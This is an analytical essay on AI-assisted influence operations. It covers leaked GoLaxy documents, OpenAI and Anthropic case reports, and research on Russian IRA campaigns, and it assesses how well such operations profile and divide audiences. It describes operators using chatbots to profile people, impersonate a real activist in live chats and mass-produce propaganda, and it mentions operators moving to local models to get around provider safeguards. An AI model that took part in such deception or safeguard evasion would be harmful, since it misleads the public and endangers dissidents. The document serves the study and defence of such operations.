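Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University found 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, which *The New York Times* first reported on in August 2025. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, they describe a company that collects data, builds precise profiles of people and spreads large-scale, AI-driven propaganda. The Taiwanese research organization Doublethink Lab later analysed the same documents. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that the lab found a system for watching Taiwanese politicians, tracking public opinion during elections and running campaigns meant to fracture Taiwanese society.

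GoLaxy's documents describe a system that monitors opinion, selects people to target, and generates and distributes messages for them. If it works as described, it combines tasks that are often separate, so what the company learns about a person can shape what that person later sees. SDA's papers describe a similar sequence, but teams of people do much of the work. The Israeli proposal alone had ten teams, three of them for monitoring and analysis.

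Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, GoLaxy produced a weekly report on 634,448 items. The company could evidently collect a lot of text, but the count doesn't measure how well its software interpreted that text. If the software had classified the stance of every item as accurately as GPT-5.6 classified Chinese conversations, it would have mislabeled about 160,000 items.

GoLaxy also planned to classify people as hardliner, friendly, swing or objective. These categories seem most useful for persuasion, since they would help an operator decide whom to leave alone and whom to try to win over. They give little information about which disputes divide people. In Taiwan, though, attitudes to China are a main source of political division, so a list of hardliners and friendly voices might also show roughly who belongs to each faction. An operator could compile much of that list from party membership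 and public statements.

Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) reports that GoLaxy also had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. As with SDA's lists, a profile doesn't show that GoLaxy sent the person anything or that the person cooperated.

People who have studied the documents disagree about how advanced the system is. In a guest essay quoted in the AI Incident Database, Goldstein and Benson wrote that AI-driven propaganda "is operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated". The Record similarly contrasted the clumsy Chinese campaigns of 2019, which repeated official slogans, with the individually tailored messages that the GoLaxy papers describe.

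Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, is more sceptical, noting that researchers who examined the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files found them at an early stage of development and apparently not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. The documents also mention limited funding and trouble operating on platforms such as Facebook. These admissions deserve more weight than the company's boasts because it has little reason to invent failures, although it might exaggerate a shortage of money to get a larger budget.

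GoLaxy has denied the main allegations, telling *The New York Times* that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling tool, had done no election-related work, and relied mainly on publicly available data for its products. The weekly report is hard to reconcile with the denial of election-related work, but it is evidence only that GoLaxy collected public posts about an election, not that it tried to influence one. Firstpost, however, reports that the documents reveal influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The fake accounts in the files show that GoLaxy was at least preparing to do more than monitor.

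### The market for opinion monitoring in China

GoLaxy is one of many companies that sell opinion monitoring in China. Its product predates the current generation of AI. Ohlberg found that by 2009 GoLaxy was already advertising software to help governments and companies detect public anger early. It used the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as an example in its marketing.

Demand for monitoring services grew after 2016, when China's central government made officials at every level responsible for responding promptly to surges of online criticism, known as "public opinion incidents". An official's career could suffer if their unit handled an incident badly. Propaganda departments, police, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices bought these services. No single company dominates the market. Many sellers belong to state media groups such as Xinhua and *People's Daily*, and others, like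 GoLaxy, came out of research institutes.

The size of this market shows that many officials think opinion monitoring is worth paying for, but it is weaker evidence that the monitoring is accurate. An official who buys a monitoring service can tell a superior that the office was prepared, even if the software misses the next scandal. The customers are mostly trying to prevent unrest. A hospital that wants early warning of complaints needs to know what people are angry about and how quickly the anger is spreading, but not which groups of patients dislike each other. An operator who wanted to divide a foreign public could reuse some of this software, but would have to look for different information.

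Many companies also sell tools for intervening in discussions, including software to manage people who post comments for the Chinese authorities. The authorities have long used government employees and volunteers to post comments supporting official positions, and the Communist Youth League has organized about 20 million part-time volunteers. Ohlberg describes one management system, from the company Beijing Wisdom Star, whose main features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. People still do much of the commenting, although the sellers call such systems "smart".

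This emphasis on managing staff is another reason to be cautious about internal figures. If supervisors judge commenters by how much they post, the commenters have a reason to post a lot and report all of it, whether or not anyone reads it. Some Chinese operators have used ChatGPT to write performance reviews about their propaganda work for their bosses, according to OpenAI researchers cited in GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

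Most of these firms concentrate on China, but a growing number of their customers want them to cover foreign platforms. Ohlberg gives two reasons. First, Chinese citizens and emigrants use those platforms, so a scandal about a Chinese city can begin abroad, and even officials in small cities with few international connections want their suppliers to monitor Western social media. Second, the government considers the platforms a place to compete with the West, and some companies sell to the army and intelligence agencies. Those customers disclose little about what they buy, so public procurement records reveal much less about their purchases than about those of hospitals.

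A company that does well in China may still struggle abroad. At home, it can combine monitoring with censorship, and its staff know the language and political system well. Abroad, it generally can't remove what other people write, and GoLaxy calls Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments" in its documents. Software designed around the worries of Chinese officials may also be poor at identifying what divides Americans or Germans.

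Chinese companies have also struggled to find enough people who can write convincingly for foreign audiences. Ohlberg expects generative AI to ease this shortage. It would help with writing first, but an analyst who has never visited a country can also use a language model to understand the slang and quarrels of a community there. GoLaxy and other companies already claim that DeepSeek's models have made their monitoring more effective, though companies that sell monitoring would probably claim this even if it were false.

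## What investigations of AI-assisted operations found

When an operator uses a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it can see the work in progress. OpenAI and Anthropic look for influence operations among their users, ban the accounts and publish some of what they find. The first nine cases in the table come from reports that OpenAI published in February, June, August and October 2026, and the next six come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The last comes from *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) by Graphika, a company that maps online networks and studied the accounts from the outside.

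| Case | AI used to study an audience | AI used to write for it | AI used for office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's "cyber special operations" | Monitoring and profiling, by the user's own account | Posts, by the user's own account | Status reports |
| "Trolling Stone" (Argentina) | None reported | Articles and comments | Instructions to staff |
| "No Bell" (Africa) | None reported | Articles and posts | None reported |
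| "Fish Food" (Russia's Rybar network) | Questions about African elections | Posts and comments | Sales proposals |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" (US) | Plans to test topics and audiences | Comments and comic strips | Work reports, data formatting |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (US and elsewhere) | Request for an opinion-monitoring system | Comments and cartoons | Work reports |
| International Burke Institute | None reported | Promotional posts and replies | Summaries of channels' activity |
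| "Dark Clark" (Latin America) | None reported | Fake leaked documents | Reports to a superior |
| "Bogus Bylines" (US–Iran conflict) | None reported | Articles, pitches and comments | Internal reports |
| Malaysian election platform | Profiles of 222 constituencies | Rewritten news, false dossiers | Dashboards |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist | Profiles of people inside Iran | Live chats and posts | Shared instruction files |
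| French agency's fake news sites | None reported | Articles in about 20 languages | None reported |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | None reported | Headlines and stories | Upload scripts |
| Kenyan political tweets | None reported | Batches of 50 tweets | None reported |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Data on opposition politicians | Scripts and posts | Contracts, staff assessments |
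| "OrdinAIry People" (Telegram) | None reported | Replies to posts | None reported |

"None reported" means only that the investigators describe no such use. Every case involves writing, and most involve some office work. Investigators describe a detailed study of an audience in only two cases, the Malaysian platform and the Iranian impersonation.

### Two campaigns about American technology

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. In the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", operators wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI thinks they belonged to a social media team at a private technology company that works for provincial governments. If so, their employer is part of the opinion-monitoring market that Ohlberg studied.

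In English comments and images, they claimed that data centres and AI were driving up demand for electricity and that ordinary households were paying for it. They based a set of comic strips on a regional newspaper's report about a capacity auction, in which power suppliers bid to be paid for being available when demand peaks. Accounts that were probably fake posted the results on X next to links to genuine news stories.

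The theme matched the most common kind of complaint about data centres on Reddit, but the operators could have found it in the newspaper they were already using. They also used the hashtag #datacentersuccess, although their campaign opposed data centres.

The operators came closest to audience research in a work report about Facebook, which they asked ChatGPT to edit. The report proposed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences, much as SDA planned to adjust its advertising in Ukraine. It is evidence only of a plan, because OpenAI describes no test results.

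The campaign's second audience was Chinese people living abroad. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and investors, and asked ChatGPT for messages to a YouTuber that would encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about failures of American policy. OpenAI considers this tactic new. It would have used a real person's existing audience, so the operators would not have needed to build their own. They also asked for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks.

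The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate technology. The operators specified that the cartoons show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. They also ordered large batches of comments in Chinese, some antisemitic, and content in Italian and Japanese. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

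These users also asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring public opinion that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it. They also wanted assessments of the risk to public order from protests, school bullying and traffic enforcement, which suggests that they worked with China's police. Such a system would warn Chinese officials of trouble, as the monitoring they buy at home does, but it would not show them which disputes divide Americans.

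### What the Breakout Scale measures

OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One on the Breakout Scale because the activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. Most posts got little or no response. OpenAI did not rate "Data Center Bandwagon" separately, but found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* explains that researchers use a six-level scale from the Brookings Institution to describe an operation's reach. Category Two operations use several platforms without breaking into genuine communities. Category Three operations reach several communities on several platforms, and Category Four operations get into mainstream media. Higher ratings require evidence of greater public attention or influence.

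An operation with fewer readers can receive a higher rating. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites seem to have published some of its articles, so OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four. "Fish Food" supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. It probably had far more readers than Trolling Stone, but OpenAI put it in Category Three because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet pick up its content.

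The two companies may also apply the scale differently. Anthropic rated the fake news operation in Bangladesh Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it reported no evidence that they reached a wider audience. OpenAI's description of Category Three in August included some signs that an operation had reached genuine audiences. By that standard, the Bangladeshi operation might have been Category Two.

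The scale also doesn't measure whether readers changed their minds or came to dislike anyone. An operation that turned the residents of one town against each other in a single Facebook group would be rated Category One, the same as a campaign that nobody noticed. A low rating is therefore stronger evidence that an operation lacked mass influence than that it did no damage to a small community.

"Fish Food" provides a more direct test of what gets a message read. A user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. The larger account also got more views per follower, about 0.25 against 0.07, so something else may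 have helped, such as the wording or how active the followers were. This is only one batch of tweets, but it supports the sceptics' view that it is harder to get attention than to produce text.

### Stories placed in the press

OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two operations that used more than fake social media accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) summarizes the findings. In the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write to editors under seven false names. They got almost 100 articles published or syndicated. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

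The comparison is useful because the operators were the same. However, some of the articles appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication, so placing an article there is much easier than persuading an editor to accept it.

The Russian case, "Dark Clark", included an attempt to exploit existing tension between Ukrainians and Poles. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose legacy is a source of that tension. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, its highest rating so far. Choosing Bandera required little or no opinion mining, because his reputation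 in Poland is common knowledge in the region.

OpenAI says that among the 30 operations it has exposed, those that place content in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. Anthropic similarly found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, including by radio and television. Breakout Scale ratings alone cannot establish this pattern, because the scale gives a higher category to anything that enters mainstream media. Operators who can get articles published may also be more skilled in other ways. Still, media placement plausibly extends reach, since newspapers and radio stations already have the audience that a new fake account lacks.

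Other operators have tried to appear authoritative in similar ways. "No Bell", a Russian operation in the February report, published articles in African media under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin existed. One of the operation's articles proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said this would antagonize President Trump's team.

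OpenAI's August 2026 report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, describes posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose "sovereignty" index favors Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts and replies, and one repeatedly asked it to summarize the activity of Telegram channels. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. The institute has disputed *Le Monde*'s coverage of the findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was the institute's partner.

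The institute's website also shows that the operators took little care to write for their readers. An article about Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light", the nickname of a former German government. A German reader would be unlikely to recognize the word.

### Reports to superiors

The Russian operators in "Dark Clark" mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. According to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, the reports revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. They also described a front organization, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, says it presented itself as a research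 platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local staff seem to have done original research in good faith, unaware that they worked for Russians.

This paperwork has the same weakness as SDA's. Bot Mutiny notes OpenAI's warning that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Press articles can confirm that a story spread, but not that the operators' superiors were told the truth about who caused it.

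The February report describes a more informative case, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit internal reports. These described "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians, with 300 operators in one province alone. The user had earlier asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included complaints about immigration, the cost of living and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but a later status report suggested the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

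One of the user's reports counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments. This figure is more believable than a boast would be, as are GoLaxy's admissions of trouble on foreign platforms. OpenAI's own search for the campaign against Takaichi found YouTube videos with no more than four views each.

The effects on individual dissidents may have been more serious. The reports mention people who lost followers, posted less or gave up, and they describe smears, false complaints to platforms and pressure on families. One of the more than 100 listed tactics was "stoking tensions in dissident communities", so someone had considered deliberately dividing a small community, though the list does not show that it worked.

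Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking operator behind a radio station in the Central African Republic used its model, Claude, to draft contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also used Claude to score staff articles and asked it which employees to dismiss. Using AI for this kind of office work makes an operation cheaper to run, but it doesn't help identify divisive issues or make messages more persuasive.

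### Operators who studied their audience

The most ambitious audience research in these reports comes from a Malaysian election platform, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul. The operators used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records. It profiled all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty, which Anthropic calls the country's most sensitive faultlines.

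Anyone who follows Malaysian politics could have named those faultlines, but a foreign contractor could use the data to find where each one mattered most. However, a census does not record what people argue about. Two constituencies with the same mix of religions may have quite different disputes, and the operators would miss this unless they also studied what people there were saying.

The rest of the platform was cruder, with about a thousand fake accounts on X and a fake news site. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, which might impress a client even if no voter noticed them. Anthropic gives no example of a message written for a particular constituency. It rated the campaign Category Two because it found no evidence that the campaign had spread into genuine communities.

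An operation aimed at Iranians came closer to tailoring. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group. The operators collected material from over 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They used nearly 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. Using about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts, they also had Claude imitate him in live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved.

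This is good evidence that some operators use AI to study people in detail and write to them individually, but weaker evidence about division. The campaign promoted the MEK's leader and attacked both the government and the monarchists, a rival opposition camp. The attacks on the monarchists could have divided the government's opponents, but Anthropic could not determine how much genuine engagement the campaign's accounts drew. Even if the messages persuaded nobody, the profiles could be dangerous because they recorded the politics and arrests of people living under a repressive government.

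A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. This resembles the "segmented realities" that Schroeder and colleagues fear, but Anthropic found no consistent ideology and thinks the agency wrote for whoever was paying. The network published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little observable response. Anthropic describes no research into which version would suit which readers.

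Other operators relied on stereotypes or on messages they had already chosen. The Bangladeshi operator wanted stories that were "hot and aggressive" and simple enough "so even village people understand". An operator in Kenya who wanted batches of 50 tweets had chosen the political messages before using Claude, and used the same template to advertise shops.

Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, not typical. If detailed audience research is uncommon even among them, it is probably rarer among the other influence operations Anthropic has found.

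### Grievances prepared in advance

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after reviewing operations such as Doppelganger and Spamouflage, a long-running network that promotes the Chinese government. It found that AI had made production faster and cheaper without making the content much better. Typical faults included bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and nearly identical headlines on supposedly separate sites. CopyCop, a Russian operation with more than 200 new websites in 2025, sometimes left its instructions to the AI in published articles. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign as sophisticated as the one GoLaxy's papers describe.

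Investigators judge reach mostly by public engagement, which can miss people who read or watch without responding. Shadow Play, a network of pro-China YouTube channels, had 120 million views, although some videos had no comments and others seemed to have only fake ones. If even a small share of those views were real, many people saw the videos. The French government's agency for foreign digital interference considered CopyCop highly visible even though its posts drew little response.

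The "OrdinAIry People" network is the clearest example of poor tailoring. It consisted of more than 500 Telegram accounts with invented identities, such as Arab immigrants or Americans living near the Mexican border. In December 2024, a channel about migration from Latin America shared a video of a Peruvian police officer who dressed as the Grinch for a drug raid. Within minutes, the network posted 28 messages under the video, many of them angry about American policy and some about Ukraine. It also posted 45 comments about the Israel–Hamas war and immigration under an advertisement for a skincare product.

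The operators had matched their personas to social groups, but their messages did not fit the conversation. For example, they responded to a joke about the Grinch with complaints about foreign policy, which they would have seen was out of place from even a quick look at the channel. Graphika concludes that their instructions to the AI listed topics and ignored context.

Members of several channels objected. Administrators deleted posts or banned accounts, and one Russian user wrote, "I'm so fed up with the bots, where is the admin." The network may have annoyed all sides in these channels rather than dividing them. But it was still active a year later. Its operators may have been content with a high volume of posts, or members may not have recognized the better comments as coming from bots.

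### What investigators may be missing

These findings are strong evidence that low-effort, repetitive campaigns exist, but only weak evidence that well-tailored ones don't. Investigators often find a network through its mistakes, such as a leftover prompt, an unnatural phrase or a burst of near-identical posts. An operator who studied a forum carefully and posted a few comments a week that fit in there would make fewer of these mistakes.

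AI companies also see only what happens on their own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly combine models from several companies, so each company may see only part of an operation. A model that runs on the operator's own computers leaves no record with any AI company. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen users move to freely downloadable models after its safeguards hindered them.

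This blind spot matters most for audience research. The Chinese user in the February report used ChatGPT for paperwork, while the colleagues the user described apparently did their monitoring and profiling with locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. If half of all operations mined opinion, but four in five of those did so on their own computers, companies would see the mining in only one operation in ten. Audience research could therefore be common even though many entries in the table read "none reported".

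Low reach is also hard to interpret when a company has stopped an operation early. Anthropic says it may catch a campaign before it has built an audience. That is a fair point about new campaigns, but it is less convincing for the French agency's network, which had already published thousands of articles.

Both companies decide which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot check the conversations. The companies benefit from appearing vigilant, and a report in which the model refuses a request is good publicity. Graphika sells monitoring services, so it has a reason to keep customers worried. Its finding that most AI content achieves little is more credible because it goes against that interest.

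OpenAI has a stake in the data centre case because it needs data centres to run its models, and the June report describes their construction as a foundation of American technological leadership. The report also covers claims about OpenAI itself, made by a network of accounts that OpenAI linked to "Tech and Tariffs". Those accounts claimed that ChatGPT had exposed users' data. OpenAI says this is false, but it is not a neutral judge of the question.

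This interest could have affected OpenAI's decision to publish a separate report on two campaigns that hardly anyone saw, and the importance it gave them. It gives less reason to doubt that the campaigns failed, because a company that wanted to exaggerate the threat would not have chosen the lowest rating. OpenAI also acknowledges that the operators exploited existing concerns about energy prices. The campaign reached so few people that it is unlikely to explain the opposition that Koyama and colleagues found on Reddit. For the same reason, it is poor grounds for suspecting any particular critic of data centres of working for China.

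## What archives of past operations show about targets and effects

AI companies can see what operators ask their chatbots for, while archives of older campaigns contain what operators published and, in some cases, how people responded. Twitter regularly released the posts of accounts it had suspended for links to governments, but stopped in 2022, according to *God says we are right!* (2026), a study of religion and propaganda on Arabic social media. In 2018, Democrats on the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives released 3,517 Facebook advertisements from a Russian campaign.

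These archives contain only the accounts that a platform identified, and Twitter has not explained in detail how it did so. *Acting the Part* (Arif, Stewart and Starbird, 2018) notes that at least one of the 2,752 accounts on Twitter's first Russian list had nothing to do with the campaign.

An operator's tweets about a police shooting may look inflammatory but be no angrier than what ordinary people were posting at the time. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) therefore used data on 26 campaigns that also includes real users' posts on the same topics from the same period.

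### An agency with several voices

Much of this research concerns the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg organization whose staff posed as Americans on social media. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) summarizes the US Senate intelligence committee's findings. Before the 2016 election, both left-leaning and right-leaning IRA personas criticized Hillary Clinton and praised Donald Trump. After Trump won, IRA accounts promoted anti-Trump feeling among left-leaning users. The IRA therefore seems to have wanted a particular winner as well as a divided public.

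Real users replied to the IRA's tweets more than two million times over nine years. *Russian Disinformation Campaigns on Twitter* (2020) analysed these replies and found three main audiences with very little overlap: conservatives, progressives and Black users. People mostly engaged with accounts that appeared to share their politics or race. The tweets that drew the most replies often appealed to racial grievances or blamed political opponents.

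### Whether the advertisements reached receptive people

In *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads*, Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues (2018) tested how well the IRA had aimed its Facebook ads. They surveyed 2,886 Americans about 485 ads that ran before the election and ranked near the top for cost, views, clicks or click rate. They asked some respondents whether they approved of an ad, others whether they would report it to the platform, and others whether it made false claims.

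To measure how divisive an advertisement was, they compared the average answers of liberals and conservatives:

divisiveness = difference between the two groups' averages ÷ largest possible difference

Approval ran from −2 to +2, and its average divisiveness score was 0.34, a gap of about 1.4 points out of a possible 4. The average scores for reporting and false claims were 0.24 and 0.17.

These scores probably overstate the division. Only about 15 to 20 people rated each advertisement on each question, including six to eight liberals and as many conservatives. If the two groups had identical, evenly split opinions, samples this small would still produce an average approval score of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 by chance. Ribeiro and colleagues also left neutral answers out of the approval averages. If one liberal strongly approved of an advertisement and seven were neutral, the liberal average would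 be +2.

The researchers identified the IRA's intended audiences by entering its targeting instructions into Facebook's advertising system, without running the advertisements. Liberals in the survey tended to approve more of advertisements aimed at more liberal audiences (a correlation of 0.41), and conservatives showed the equivalent pattern (0.32). Intended audiences were also slightly less likely to report the advertisements (−0.17 for liberals and −0.15 for conservatives). The IRA was therefore better than chance at reaching sympathetic people, but a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in approval.

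People also clicked on the advertisements unusually often, at an average rate of 10.8%, compared with 0.9% for Facebook advertisements across all industries. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign of very efficient targeting. It could also mean that people in general are more likely to click on posts about politics or identity than on commercial advertisements. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show the same advertisements to people the IRA had not targeted.

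The IRA may have needed little audience research of its own, because Facebook suggested interests to target. An advertiser who entered one interest would get a list of others that attracted similar people. About 64% of the advertisements Ribeiro and colleagues checked combined at least three interests that this tool would have suggested together. This is only circumstantial evidence that the IRA used the tool, since anyone who had thought of "Islam" could think of "Ramadan" without help. The same is true of the most common interests, African-American history and the civil rights movement.

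The advertisements cost $34.50 each on average, or about $121,000 in total, and over a quarter apparently never ran. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one, according to *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016* (2020).

An advertisement that mostly reaches people who agree with it doesn't divide its audience, but it might make that audience more hostile to outsiders. Clicks and approval scores can't show whether it does.

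### Both sides of Black Lives Matter

In late 2017, three researchers at the University of Washington recognized several accounts on Twitter's list of IRA accounts from their research on arguments about the Black Lives Matter movement and its opponents. They had not known that some of the participants worked in Russia.

*Examining Trolls and Polarization with a Retweet Network* (Stewart, Arif and Starbird, 2018) maps retweets among 22,020 accounts, using 2016 tweets that mentioned both a shooting and one of three slogans: Black Lives Matter, Blue Lives Matter (which supports the police) or All Lives Matter. Nearly 92% of the accounts fell into two clusters, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The researchers found 22 Internet Research Agency (IRA) accounts in the left-leaning cluster and seven in the right-leaning one.

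The IRA's posts seldom spread from one cluster to the other. Its most successful left-leaning account received 702 retweets, 86% of them from the left-leaning cluster and 0.4% from the right-leaning one. Its most successful right-leaning account received 235, with 95% from the right and 0.9% from the left. The IRA was therefore writing separate messages for two camps that had already formed, whereas the machine in "Sort by Controversial" finds a single statement that splits everyone who reads it.

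Arif and colleagues then read the accounts' profiles and thousands of their tweets. Some posed as proud Black Americans and others as proud white conservatives, often from the South. Others posed as local news outlets or political groups on either side. The personas relied on stereotypes, but two were convincing enough to rank among the ten most retweeted accounts in the left-leaning cluster.

IRA accounts received 1,960 of the 58,698 retweets in the network, or 3.3%. That is a large share for 29 of 22,020 accounts, but a small part of the total. The two sides had also been arguing for years, so the map doesn't show that the IRA caused the division. Arif and colleagues decline to estimate the IRA's impact.

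The first paper suggested that the IRA had infiltrated the left-leaning side more deeply. The second warned against comparing the sides, partly because Twitter had since suspended more accounts, particularly on the right, and the researchers could not tell whether those belonged to the IRA. The number of accounts detected on each side also depends partly on where the platform has looked.

### What operators could do before generative AI

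The IRA did all this largely without generative AI, so its work is a baseline for judging what AI adds. Paid staff could already imitate opposed groups, write to each in its own style and attract real followers. A demonstration that a language model can do the same shows that AI can replace some of their labour, but not that it gives operators a new ability.

Past operations took a lot of human labour that language models could replace. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a team of 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week at the campaign's height, across 470 pages, accounts and groups. That is only about 2.5 items per person a week, so the count must leave out much of their work. Twitter's archive alone contains about 8.8 million IRA tweets, many of them in Russian.

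AI might make the biggest difference in communities that were too small to interest the IRA. Race and immigration divide hundreds of millions of Americans, so the IRA could use one set of personas for years. It would not have been worth hiring someone to learn about a dispute over a library branch, but it might be worth spending a few cents on computing to have AI do it.

### What seven campaigns posted

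Ferrara used Twitter's archive to compare the hostile content of seven campaigns, which together posted 25.08 million tweets from 8,275 accounts. Half of the 5,457 hostile posts in the study attacked people for their identity, but the share varied greatly between campaigns:

| Campaign | Attacks on identity groups | Partisan attacks | Attacks on states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: anti-Muslim and US divisions | 68.0% | 22.2% | 9.8% |
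| Russia: IRA | 60.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% |
| Iran: against Israel and Saudi Arabia | 32.0% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| Iran: geopolitics and South Asia | 29.5% | 19.6% | 50.9% |
| Venezuela: domestic, in Spanish | 3.9% | 94.2% | 1.9% |
| Venezuela: aimed at the US, in English | 22.5% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| Bengali-language, domestic | 48.4% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| All seven | 50.1% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

The Spanish-language Venezuelan campaign was hostile almost entirely along party lines, while the two Russian campaigns mostly attacked people for traits such as religion or ethnicity. A single "hate rate" would hide this difference. The overall figures also depend on which campaigns are in the sample, and the last campaign had only 11 accounts and a few dozen hostile posts.

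The 5,457 posts are only some of the hostile posts among the 25 million, so dividing the first number by the second would greatly understate how common hostility was. Software first selected tweets that contained hostile cues and a possible target. A small language model then classified 40,464 pairs of tweet and target under a lenient instruction and a strict one, and only pairs labelled hostile under both were kept. A fixed rule sorted these mainly by whom they attacked.

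Ferrara also applied a narrower definition of hate, which requires a post to attack an identity group and either dehumanize people or call for their exclusion or harm. Only 18.7% of the hostile posts met this definition. In random samples of 2,000 tweets per campaign, such posts were clearly more than rare only in the anti-Muslim Russian campaign, where the lower bound on their share was 1.6%.

These labels matched human judgment less closely on borderline posts than on randomly chosen ones. On 100 random posts, the software agreed closely with a human about which were hostile (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82). On 102 posts chosen because they were borderline, its kappa with the majority of three experts was only 0.44, and the experts agreed with one another little better.

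A better model doesn't solve this problem. Ferrara tested nineteen models, and the best scored 0.60 when compared with the majority of experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 against one expert but 0.36 against another. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer model, flagged only about one in five of the borderline posts that most of the experts considered hostile. A researcher who switched to it halfway through a project might report a sharp drop in hostility when only the model had changed. The test used about 100 posts, so small differences between models mean little, but the differences here are large.

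The 50.1% figure is also imprecise. The sorting rule matched an expert's category for 68% of 110 posts, and the share ranged from 45.1% to 66.9% when Ferrara tried stricter and looser definitions of an attack on identity. The finding that the campaigns differ is more reliable than any single percentage, because a gap as large as the one between 3.9% and 68.0% would remain even with many labelling errors.

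To check the method, Ferrara applied it to English-language IRA tweets from accounts that researchers at Clemson University had sorted into roles by hand. The software found hostility in 5% to 17% of the candidate posts from the four kinds of troll account, but in only about 1% of those from accounts that imitated news feeds. Among attacks on identity, right-wing personas mostly targeted Muslims (61%) and immigrants (24%), while left-wing personas most often targeted ethnic or racial groups (47%). Both kinds of persona attacked political opponents more often than identity groups, the reverse of the IRA's overall result in the table. The two samples differ in language and selection, so the balance between political and identity attacks seems to depend heavily on which IRA tweets are examined.

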